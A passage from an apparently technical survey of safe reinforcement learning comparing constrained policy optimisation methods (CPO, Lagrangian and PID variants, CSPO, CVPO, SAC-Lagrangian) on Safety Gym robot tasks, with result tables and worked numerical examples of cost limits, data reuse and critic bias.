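Achiam and colleagues used the same step size in their experiments, with γ = 0.995. At that value the excess is about 5,630 times ε, and the highest possible cost is 200. Shrinking the step reduces the excess only slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of δ. When ε is 1, reducing the excess from 1,400 to 1 would require a step size about two million times smaller.

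The theory does support an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit, provided the starting policy does and the estimates are exact. This update replaces the trust region with a penalty on any change to the policy. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because the penalty is so large for discount factors near 1 that the policy might hardly change during training. Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to another type of constraint and obtains a bound with the same dependence on 1/(1 − γ)². Like the original bound, it does not account for the error from estimating costs and advantages from a finite batch.

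Violations can be small even when the worst-case bound is loose, but the case for CPO then depends on how it performs in experiments.

### CPO's first tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which did only the Circle task. They averaged each result over five training runs for the point mass and ten for the other agents. They also trained a Lagrangian method with the same trust region for comparison, so the two methods differed mainly in how they set the multiplier.

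CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there on every task. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, its cost was near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around update 350 (about 35 million samples, at 100,000 per update). The cost then spiked because the multiplier, which had suited a slower ant, could not rise quickly enough.

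Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within its limit but greatly reduced its reward. Fixed penalties did even worse on Ant-Circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

These results make CPO look better at meeting the cost limit than it would alone, because the cost included a margin for error. Achiam and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and added that probability to the cost. In every task except Point-Gather, the curves comparing CPO with the Lagrangian method show this inflated cost. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the predictor, and adding the predictor removed almost all of the remaining error.

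### The Safety Gym results

Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on the eighteen constrained environments of Safety Gym. They made three training runs per environment. Each run used 10 million samples for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo. Each update used a fresh batch of 30,000 samples for Point and Car and 60,000 for Doggo, so a run had about 330 updates for Point and Car and 1,670 for Doggo. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so each batch contained 30 episodes, or 60 for Doggo.

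To average over environments, they divided each result by that of PPO trained without a cost limit. A return of 0.5 means the method earned half of PPO's reward. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same amount for PPO. A method that meets the limit scores 0 on violation, and PPO scores 1 on every measure by definition.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Point only: return, violation | Doggo only: return, violation |
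|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.44, 0.98 | 0.69, 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.00, 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.01, 0.35 | 0.55, 1.07 |

If unconstrained PPO had 125 unsafe steps per episode, 100 above the limit of 25, a violation of 0.59 would mean about 84 unsafe steps and a violation of 0.03 about 28. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit, but CPO did not. On Doggo, CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO's, even though PPO was trained without the limit.

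The cost rates of the Lagrangian methods are much further from zero than their violations because the cost rate includes every unsafe step, even those the untrained robot takes and the 25 per episode that the limit permits. A run with exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode would have no violation, but its normalised cost rate would be 0.25 if PPO averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode over its own run.

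Ray and colleagues ranked methods by constraint compliance first and reward second, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO on Doggo even though its average return there was zero. A robot that makes no progress on its task can comply easily, so low constraint violation alone is weak evidence that a method works well.

### Why CPO missed the limit

Ray and colleagues noted that their result contradicted the one from CPO's first tests. They blamed approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the tasks in those tests. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference.

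CPO's cost estimates can be wrong because the linear approximation of cost is accurate only for small steps, the batch average is noisy, and the networks that estimate advantages can underestimate future cost. Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor, which had compensated for such errors in the earlier tests. They did not run CPO with the predictor, so their results don't show how much its absence, rather than the difficulty of the tasks, contributed to CPO's constraint violations.

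The Lagrangian methods estimate advantages from the same kind of batches, so approximation error alone does not explain the gap. A likely reason is that their multiplier accumulates past violations. If the policy stays 20 unsafe steps over the limit, for whatever reason, the multiplier grows at every update until the cost comes down. CPO recalculates its multiplier at each update from the current estimates alone. If those estimates wrongly predict that a step will restore compliance, the next update does not take the failed step into account. This let CPO react faster than the Lagrangian method on Ant-Circle, but it also means that CPO can keep exceeding the limit when its estimates are wrong in the same direction every time.

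The Lagrangian methods' return is low partly because they try to avoid hazards, whereas PPO earns much of its reward by driving through them. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's return on the nine easier environments and 15% on the nine harder ones, where unsafe objects are denser and detours are longer. CPO's policies were not restricted to safe routes, so its higher return is not evidence that it found better safe routes.

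The other source is a failure to learn. Doggo learned to walk and scored well when training had no cost limit, but none of the constrained methods produced a Doggo that walked safely, even though they made real progress on several tasks with the Point robot. The penalty probably began to affect training before Doggo had learned to walk, when the simplest way to reduce cost was to stay still. Ray and colleagues set the algorithms' parameters by hand and warned that the scores did not represent each one's best performance.

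### Damping the multiplier

Accumulating past violations also makes the multiplier overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory, the study of how to keep a system such as a heater at a set level. The standard multiplier is proportional to the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit, so the penalty is strongest just when it is no longer needed. The penalty starts to shrink only after the cost drops below the limit, so it pushes the cost well below it.

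Lagrangian methods have been proven to eventually find a good policy within the limit, but Stooke and colleagues observed that these proofs offer little help with safety during training. The proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so there can be many unsafe updates before the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy adds two terms:

λ = K_I × (sum of violations so far) + K_P × (current violation) + K_D × (rise in cost since the last update, counted as 0 if the cost fell), or 0 if the total comes out negative.

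The designer chooses the constants K_I, K_P and K_D. The first term is the integral term, the second is the proportional term and the third is the derivative term, hence the name PID. In the following invented example, all three constants are 0.01 and the limit is 25. The cost starts at the limit, climbs to 45 and comes back down. Every column uses the same costs so that the multipliers can be compared.

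| Update | Cost | Violation | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term | λ, with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the integral alone, λ is still at its highest value when the cost returns to the limit. The proportional term makes the penalty strong from the first violation and reduces it as the violation shrinks. The derivative term strengthens the penalty only while the cost is rising, as in the first two updates.

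Stooke and colleagues showed mathematically that the proportional term damps oscillations without changing the solution training settles on. The derivative term corrects for changes early but can make training unstable. They added the terms to PPO and reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. In their opening example, Doggo presses buttons. Cost and penalty swing throughout training with the standard multiplier, but the swings die down with the PID version. The cost limit was 200, eight times the limit in the original Safety Gym tests, so the example shows steadier control under a much looser requirement.

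With the new terms, the designer must choose three constants instead of one, and Stooke and colleagues left the theory of how to choose them to future work.

### CSPO and the state of the on-policy line

A recent successor to these methods scales the penalty by how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argued in *CSPO* that no fixed correction strength suits every policy, because a strong correction overshoots when a small change to the network has a large effect on cost, and a weak one takes too long when the cost hardly responds.

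Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a term that acts only while the policy is over the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + α × violation / G².

G is the size of the cost gradient, the rate at which cost changes when the network's parameters move in the steepest direction. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the violation to remove. With α = 0.3 and a violation of 10, the algorithm aims to reduce cost by 3. This takes a parameter change of 1.5 if G is 2, or 0.15 if G is 20. In practice, the algorithm spreads the correction over many small updates that also aim to increase reward, and it limits and smooths its estimates of G because they are noisy. The extra term is zero once the policy satisfies the constraint, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

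Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method five times for 10 million samples, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the return for six of the tasks, with the cost per episode in brackets, both from the last 100 of each run's 500 batches.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.58 (26.9) | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |
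| CarGoal | 26.67 (27.4) | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 7.02 (25.0) | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| CarButton | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |

In these figures, CPO still exceeds the limit on four of the six tasks, but on three of them by only two or three unsafe steps, compared with dozens in 2019. PPO-Lagrangian now earns about as much reward as CPO on the Goal tasks, whereas in the original tests on the Point robot it earned about a third as much. The two studies used different task versions, software and settings, so it is unclear which change mattered. Still, the comparison suggests that CPO's large violations in 2019 were partly due to how it was implemented and tuned.

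PID-Lagrangian did well on Ant and Hopper, but on the four navigation tasks it got little reward, far less than the standard Lagrange multiplier method it was meant to improve. Its controller constants may have suited Ant and Hopper but not the navigation tasks.

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, it earned 2,008, while at least four other methods earned more without breaking the limit, including PID-Lagrangian with 2,798. CSPO's lead is therefore less general than Belouadah and colleagues' claim that it consistently achieved the best returns on locomotion. They also set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, so CSPO had the benefit of a setting matched to the type of task.

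CSPO's clearest gain is in recovery time. On PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 batches to return to the limit after exceeding it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID-Lagrangian. At 20,000 samples per batch, that is about 62,000 samples instead of 142,000 or 130,000. CSPO exceeded the limit in fewer batches than PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal (66 against 112), about the same number on Ant (about 122 each), and more on PointButton (104 against 83).

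The runs used 10 million samples, as many as those of the Point and Car robots in 2019. CSPO had shorter violations and somewhat higher reward, but the experiments do not show that it needs fewer samples.

### Hazards that the robot no longer meets

Ray and colleagues argue that a method without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events", and their argument is strongest when the limit is strict. A robot exactly at the Safety Gym limit has 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 750 in a batch of 30,000 samples. Every update therefore has plenty of recent examples of what to avoid, but only because the robot keeps behaving unsafely. If the limit were zero and the robot reached it, the next batches would contain no unsafe steps. Even a large multiplier would then have no effect, because there would be no recorded cost to multiply, and the update would favour routes that earned more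 reward. Over time the robot could drift back towards the hazards and have to learn to avoid them again.

"Must continually experience" is slightly too strong. The network that predicts future cost retains some information about earlier hazards in its parameters, although retraining on each new batch can gradually erase it. A failure predictor like the one in CPO's first tests also flags states that are close to danger, so the algorithm can learn from near misses, but it still needs real failures to learn what a near miss looks like.

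A replay buffer stores past failures, so the algorithm can keep learning from rare and serious accidents that a fresh batch will seldom contain. But it loses the direct count of its current policy's unsafe steps. Having a buffer also does not guarantee less harm. In Eckel and colleagues' tests on the hopping robot, SAC-Lagrangian had a far higher cost rate than CPO, which has no buffer.

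## Reusing old data: Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

### How often a method uses each sample

A replay buffer lets a method learn far more from the same amount of driving. In a 10-million-step Safety Gym run, an on-policy method that uses 30,000 steps per batch collects about 333 batches. CPO makes one policy update from each batch, and PPO makes a few passes over it. The policy doesn't change while a batch is being collected, so if the robot hits something on the first step, it follows the same policy for the other 29,999.

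A typical off-policy method makes one update after every step, using 256 records drawn at random from the replay buffer. Over 10 million steps, it makes 2.56 billion draws. If the method never deletes a record, it uses each one about 256 times on average. Early records are used more because they are available for longer. A record added a fraction x of the way through the run is used about 256 × ln(1/x) times on average, which is about 1,180 times for a record added at the 1 per cent mark and 177 times for one added halfway through.

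Most buffers have a fixed size and drop their oldest records. If a buffer holds a million records, each record stays for a million updates and has a 256-in-a-million chance of selection at each, so the average is again 256. In general,

average uses per sample = batch size × update-to-data ratio,

where the update-to-data ratio is the number of updates per new sample.

The critics can learn something different each time a record is reused, though 256 uses of one record are not as good as 256 new records. Suppose that in an early episode the robot drives from a doorway to a corner and turns back. In a later episode it reaches the same corner from another side and drives on into a hazard. The cost critic learns from the later episode that driving on from the corner is dangerous. When the algorithm draws the early record again, it checks which action the current policy would take at the corner.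 If that policy would drive on, the predicted cost of going from the doorway to the corner rises, although no episode went from the doorway into the hazard. On-policy methods also train networks to predict future cost, but they can combine episodes like this only within a single batch.

Reusing old data helps most with rare events. If one step in 100,000 ends in a collision, about 74 per cent of on-policy batches contain no collision. A buffer of a million records contains about ten collisions, and an off-policy method that makes 30,000 updates from that buffer draws a collision record about 77 times.

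*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that reuse can also introduce error through stale data and repeated critic updates.

### Choosing better actions before training the network

SAC-Lagrangian updates its policy network by following the gradient of Q_r − λQ_c while the critics and the multiplier λ are also changing. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this combination can make training unstable. Their algorithm, CVPO, first calculates how likely each action should be in each state, and only then trains the policy network to reproduce those probabilities.

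The algorithm comes from treating safe reinforcement learning as an inference problem, in which the aim is to infer which of the permitted actions the robot most likely took, assuming that it succeeded at its task. The two halves of the update are called the E-step and the M-step after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between the same kinds of step. Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), an earlier algorithm without a cost limit, had the same structure.

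In each round, the robot runs 20 episodes with its current policy and adds them to the buffer. The algorithm then draws 300 records and uses them to update the reward and cost critics. For the state in each record, it samples several actions from the current policy, and the critics estimate the reward and cost of each.

The E-step looks for the action probabilities q with the highest predicted reward, under two conditions. The predicted cost, averaged over the states in the batch, must be within the limit, and the average KL divergence between q and the current policy must be at most ε₂. The solution has a simple form:

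q(a|s) = π_k(a|s) × exp((Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a)) / η) / Z(s).

Here π_k is the current policy, and Z(s) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost become more likely. The multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, and a higher temperature η keeps the probabilities closer to those of the current policy.

In the following invented example, the robot has three possible actions, the limit on predicted cost is 5 and η is 2.

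| | Q_r | Q_c | Current policy | Reweighted, λ = 0 | Reweighted, λ = 0.439 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazard | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70.7% | 34.4% |
| Along its edge | 9 | 5 | 25% | 21.4% | 31.2% |
| Around it | 7 | 0 | 25% | 7.9% | 34.4% |
| Average predicted cost | | | 6.25 | 8.14 | 5.00 |
| Average predicted reward | | | 9.00 | 9.55 | 8.66 |

The reweighting puts more weight on the hazard when λ is 0. With λ at 0.439, the predicted cost falls to the limit, and the predicted reward is only 0.34 lower than under the current policy. The KL divergence from the current policy is then about 0.05, so the E-step would find these values of λ and η if ε₂ were 0.05.

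To find the two values, CVPO minimises

λd + ηε₂ + η × (average over states of log(average over actions of exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η))),

where the second average is over actions sampled from the current policy. This function is convex, so a standard solver cannot get stuck in a minimum that is merely the best nearby. Liu, Cen and colleagues also proved that the minimum is unique in most cases. However large the policy network is, the solver has only two unknowns.

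The limit d in this formula has to be on the same scale as the critic's predictions, which are of discounted cost. Liu, Cen and colleagues convert a per-episode limit by multiplying it by (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)), where T is the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, Safety Gym's limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. The conversion assumes that violations are equally likely at every step, so it is only approximate for a robot that encounters most hazards early or late in the episode.

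### Training the network to match

The M-step is supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning in which a network learns to match given answers. The algorithm adjusts the network to maximise

the average over states of Σ q(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the sampled actions,

while keeping its KL divergence from the current policy below a threshold ε. In the example, the network would learn to choose the three actions with probabilities close to 34, 31 and 34 per cent.

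Without the threshold, the network can fit one batch too closely. When Liu, Cen and colleagues removed it, the agent earned less reward on two of the tasks they show and exceeded the cost limit on a third.

This separation lets CVPO use old data. CPO needs a fresh batch because it averages costs over the states that its current policy visits. CVPO needs the buffer only to train its critics on recorded responses from the environment and to supply states. It samples the actions that it reweights from the current policy, so it does not matter which policy chose the recorded actions.

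But the states still reflect where earlier policies took the robot, so the E-step enforces the limit on average over a mixture of old and new states, which may be more or less dangerous than those the robot meets now.

CVPO can provably recover from a bad update if the policy before the update satisfies the limit and ε is smaller than ε₂. Even if the M-step goes badly wrong, the old policy stays within reach of the next E-step, which can therefore find action probabilities that satisfy the limit. For the type of policy used in the experiments, Liu, Cen and colleagues extended this guarantee to two bad updates in a row, provided ε is sufficiently small and less than an eighth of ε₂.

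Constrained Variational Policy Optimization bounds the violation after a single update, but the bound is no more useful than CPO's. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,500 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state, compared with 1,400 for CPO. The bound is slightly looser than CPO's because the M-step does not check the cost.

The guarantees also depend on the critics' predictions being correct. Like CPO, CVPO solves for λ from scratch at each update, so a cost critic that consistently underestimates costs will keep λ too small. Liu, Cen and colleagues identified better prediction of future violations as an important problem for later work.

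### The experiments

Liu, Cen and colleagues tested CVPO on five tasks built on Safety Gym and a version of it that runs on another physics engine. In Car-Circle, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay between two boundaries. In Point-Goal and Car-Goal, the robot presses a series of target buttons while avoiding fixed obstacles and wrong buttons. Point-Button and Car-Button add moving obstacles. The researchers trained each method ten times per task.

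The off-policy baselines were SAC and two related algorithms, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3). Each used a Lagrange multiplier with the PID terms that Stooke and colleagues introduced, which makes them stronger baselines than versions with a basic multiplier. The on-policy baselines were CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO without a cost limit showed how much reward an agent could earn if it ignored cost.

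CVPO stayed closer to the cost limit than the off-policy baselines and still earned high reward, comparable to that of unconstrained TRPO, which is surprising for a method that has to avoid hazards. Among the on-policy baselines, CPO exceeded the limit on the Goal and Button tasks. PPO-Lagrangian did better on cost, but its reward was low and varied widely.

Liu, Cen and colleagues compared the finished policies by plotting the spread of costs over the last fifth of each training run. The on-policy baselines met the cost limit better than the off-policy baselines. The off-policy baselines reused old data as CVPO did, with networks of the same size and the same rule for updating the cost critic, but a replay buffer and a well-damped multiplier were not enough to keep them within the limit. CVPO's better result therefore probably comes partly from how it updates its policy, although it also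 had several settings that the baselines lacked.

On the same plot, at least three quarters of CVPO's costs were below the limit. Liu, Cen and colleagues took this as a sign that CVPO satisfies the limit in every state, not only on average. That conclusion is too strong, because up to a quarter of the costs could still be above the limit, and the E-step they preferred in practice averages predicted cost over a batch of states.

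The tasks were also easier to learn than the originals. To save computing time, Liu, Cen and colleagues shortened the episodes, and in the Goal tasks they fixed the positions of the buttons and obstacles, which Safety Gym rearranges in every episode. They state that CVPO also works on the original tasks but may need different settings and much longer training.

### A thousand times fewer violations

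Liu, Cen and colleagues claim "up to 1000 times better sample efficiency than on-policy baselines". The number comes from a plot of reward against all the violations that a method has accumulated in training so far, with violations on a logarithmic scale. To reach the same reward, CVPO accumulated between a hundredth and a thousandth of the violations of the baselines. The ratio is therefore

baseline's total violations at a given reward ÷ CVPO's total violations at the same reward.

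The number of samples does not appear in it. The paper defines sample efficiency as needing few violations and few samples to reach a given reward, so the claim fits the paper's definition, but most readers would take it to mean that the method needs a thousandth of the samples. The learning curves show that the on-policy methods needed many more samples, but they don't quantify the difference.

Total violations equal the number of samples multiplied by the cost rate, so a method can have far fewer violations than another by lowering both. Suppose a baseline reaches a given reward after 5 million samples with a cost rate of 0.05, and an off-policy method reaches it after 100,000 samples with a cost rate of 0.0125. The baseline commits 250,000 violations and the off-policy method commits 1,250, which is 200 times fewer, because it uses 50 times fewer samples and violates the constraint a quarter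 as often per sample.

Reward per unit of accumulated cost is a useful measure for this comparison. It counts every violation on the way to a given result, whereas the cost rate averages violations over the length of the run. It also combines sample efficiency and safety during training, which matters to anyone affected by what happens during training.

But the plot does not show whether the policy at that point is safe. One agent might reach a reward of 15 after 2,000 violations by driving through hazards, with a current cost of 60 per episode. Another might get there after 4,000 violations with a current cost of 5. The first agent looks better on the plot, although its policy is more dangerous. The ratio also depends on the reward level chosen for the comparison, and it is undefined if one method never reaches that level. Readers also need the curves of cost per episode, which Liu, Cen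 and colleagues provide.

### Sample efficiency and computing time

Each CVPO update takes a lot of computation. If the algorithm samples 32 actions for each of 300 states, each critic must evaluate 9,600 state-action pairs before the solver can start. The solver also ran on a CPU, not on the GPU that usually trains the networks. Liu, Cen and colleagues acknowledged that their method saves samples but is not very computationally efficient.

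Simpler off-policy methods can also be slow. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares five algorithms on a simulated underwater robot that follows a pipeline. PPO and TRPO each trained on 20 million steps in a little over 7 minutes. The off-policy algorithms used between 1.8 and 9 million steps but took 29 minutes (DDPG), 34 minutes (SAC) and 82 minutes (TD3). The on-policy methods ran at about 45,000 steps per second, about 25 to 50 times faster than the off-policy ones.

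Whether an on-policy or off-policy method finishes first depends on how long each sample takes to collect. Suppose an on-policy method needs 10 million samples, while an off-policy method needs 1 million and spends 2 milliseconds on an update after each one. The table leaves out the time the on-policy method spends on updates.

| Speed of data collection | On-policy, 10 million samples | Off-policy, 1 million samples |
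|---|---|---|
| 45,000 steps per second, fast simulator | 3.7 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 20 steps per second, real robot | 5.8 days | 14 hours |

The two methods take equally long at 4,500 steps per second. On a real robot, where each step takes much longer, using a tenth as many samples saves days. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SERL, an off-policy system that learned assembly and cable-routing tasks on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes.

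*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares SAC and PPO on 18 simulated control tasks, with six training runs each. SAC generally needed fewer samples, but PPO often reached good performance sooner because it collected data from 2,048 copies of the simulator at once, while SAC used only one. People commonly run the two algorithms this way, but the result compares two set-ups and does not show that off-policy learning is inherently slow. Hamed and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed testing parallel versions of SAC next.

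### Off-policy learning with thousands of simulators

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) had already run an off-policy method in parallel. In *FastTD3*, they trained TD3 on many simulators at once, with batches of 32,768 records and only 2 to 8 updates for every 128 to 4,096 new samples. At the low end, 2 updates per 4,096 samples, the update-to-data ratio is about 0.0005, but the algorithm uses each record 32,768 × 2 / 4,096 = 16 times on average. At the high end, 8 updates per 128 samples, the average is 2,048 times. The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a method reuses its data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers report the batch size and the amount of replay as well as the numbers of updates and samples.

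FastTD3 learned a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one GPU, whereas earlier algorithms had failed at many tasks in the same suite after 48 hours. It also trained walking policies faster than PPO in two other suites, especially on rough ground. With more updates per sample, it needed fewer samples but took longer to train, so sample efficiency and speed can conflict even within a single algorithm.

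In a follow-up, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained two types of humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer GPU. FastTD3 and a parallel version of SAC, FastSAC, both learned to walk much sooner than PPO. Here, more updates per simulator step usually made training faster. Simulating rough ground is slow, so the computer spends much of its time waiting for new data, and extra learning from old data adds little training time. Parallel simulation therefore reduces the value of reuse only when the simulator produces new data fast enough.

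The speed depended on careful tuning. A straightforward version of FastSAC was unstable until Seo and colleagues changed, among other things, how much the robot explores at the start, how the networks scale their internal signals and how strongly training shrinks their weights. The best way to combine two critics' predictions also differed between the two papers. FastTD3 generally did better when it trained on the lower prediction, while the later versions did better with the average. The best discount factor was 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for imitating human movements.

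Tuning also affected behaviour in ways the reward score did not show. With a reward function designed for PPO, FastTD3 learned to walk with abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but PPO trained with the same penalties walked too slowly to be useful. Comparing both algorithms with the same reward function may therefore favour the one it was designed for.

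*WarpSAC* (2026) continues this work and compares its algorithm with FlashSAC, another fast variant, on four suites of parallel simulations. For three of the suites, the plots of results against time use WarpSAC's timings for FlashSAC as well, so they cannot be used to compare how long each algorithm takes per step.

Seo and colleagues penalised undesirable movements within the reward and set no separate limit on cost. Their results show that off-policy learning can be fast when run in parallel, but do not show that it can also stay within a cost limit at that speed.

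Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, did use a limit, with CPO and two other on-policy methods. Their robots took only 10 steps between updates in each of 2,000 to 8,000 simulators. Hardly any episode finishes in 10 steps, so the algorithm has no recent total cost to compare with the limit. Lim and Yoo started the simulators at different points of the episode, so that together they covered all of it, and added up the costs from each part. They also tightened the limit by a margin to allow for sampling error and for a mismatch caused by old policies, since each stretch of 10 steps begins wherever earlier policies had taken the robot. On-policy learning with very short stretches therefore has a mild form of the stale-data problem.

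The table gives CPO's results for the Point robot on a Goal task with a limit of 25, averaged over eight training runs.

| Simulators | Cost estimate | Reward | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Last finished episodes | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| 2,000 | Staggered starts | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| 2,000 | Staggered starts and margin | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | Staggered starts and margin | 18.8 | 21.2 |

With 2,000 simulators, the margin brought the cost well under the limit but halved the reward. With 8,000, the estimate was more precise, so the margin could be smaller and the robot could operate closer to the limit. For the same number of samples, the parallel runs generally got less reward than ordinary runs, but the largest parallel run matched the ordinary reward in much less time. By default, each run had 500 updates, or 10 million samples with 2,000 simulators and 40 million with 8,000. At an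 equal cost rate, the larger run would have four times as many unsafe steps.

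## Underestimated costs: SAC-Lagrangian and its conservative successor

SAC-Lagrangian sets its Lagrange multiplier from a cost critic's predictions instead of a count of unsafe steps, and those predictions tend to be too low. The critic predicts discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is about 2.5 on that scale, so each 0.1 of predicted cost corresponds to about one unsafe step per episode.

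### How the error arises

Suppose the robot can take either of two actions, and both have a true cost of 2.6, slightly over the limit. The critic's prediction for each action is off by 0.4, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each prediction is then either 3.0 or 2.2, which is correct on average. But training moves the policy towards the action with the lower predicted cost. Both predictions are 3.0 only a quarter of the time, so the lower one averages

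0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 2.2 = 2.4.

The multiplier changes in proportion to the predicted cost minus the limit. That difference averages 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 but should be 2.6 − 2.5 = +0.1, so the multiplier falls when it should rise.

The bias grows with the number of actions. With ten actions, at least one prediction is almost certain to be 2.2. The bias also grows when predictions are noisier. If the errors are 0.8 instead of 0.4, the lower of two predictions averages 2.2. Thrun and Schwartz described this effect in 1993. In ordinary reinforcement learning the bias has the opposite sign, because a policy that favours actions with high predicted reward tends to choose those whose predictions are too high. TD3 counters this by training two reward critics and using the lower prediction.

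SAC-Lagrangian's policy shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, so predicted costs have no effect when λ is 0. As λ grows, the policy shifts more strongly towards actions with low predicted costs. The underestimation of costs should therefore be worst when the penalty is high, which is usually when the robot is over its limit.

The error also spreads to earlier states, because each training target includes 0.99 times the prediction for the next state. If that prediction is 0.2 too low, the target is 0.198 too low. At the earlier state, the policy again favours actions with low predictions, which adds a new error to the inherited one. A new underestimate of 0.002 at each step builds up to 0.002 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or about 0.2, which is the whole gap between 2.6 and 2.4.

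Old data make the individual errors larger. The replay buffer holds actions that earlier policies took, but the training target uses the predicted cost of the action that the current policy would take. If few records cover that action, the data do little to correct a prediction that is too low. Once the robot tries the action, its true cost enters the buffer but affects training slowly. A 1,000-step episode makes up 0.1 per cent of a buffer of a million records, so a random batch of 256 has less than a one-in-four chance of including any record from that episode.

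### Why cost tolerates less error than reward

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that multiplier methods suit off-policy learning less well than on-policy learning because they are sensitive to errors in the size of predicted costs. Adding 5 to every predicted reward would not change which action the policy prefers. But the algorithm compares predicted cost with a fixed number, so subtracting 0.2 from every predicted cost could reverse the direction of the multiplier, even though the order of the actions would stay the same.

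A constant underestimate has the same effect as a looser limit. The multiplier stops changing when the predicted cost equals 2.5. If every prediction is 0.5 too low, the true cost is 3.0, or about 30 unsafe steps per episode. PID terms on the multiplier do not help, because they damp its swings around the wrong level. This may be why the off-policy baselines in the CVPO experiments had trouble staying within the limit even though their multipliers had PID terms.

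The same error does more damage under a strict limit. A limit of 5 unsafe steps is about 0.5 in discounted cost, so an underestimate of 0.5 would double the permitted cost, whereas under a limit of 25 steps the increase would be a fifth.

### Measuring the bias

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian's cost estimates by running the current policy for 100 test episodes at points throughout training. They subtracted the average discounted cost of those episodes from the critic's prediction. On both of the tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy did badly at staying within the limit.

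If the discounted cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 3, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.3, which is small enough to detect a severe bias but not one of 0.2. With 1,000-step episodes, each check takes 100,000 samples, a tenth of a 1-million-sample run. Researchers can do this in a simulator, but an algorithm that repeated it throughout training would lose the sample efficiency that off-policy learning is meant to provide.

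### WCSAC and the worst episodes

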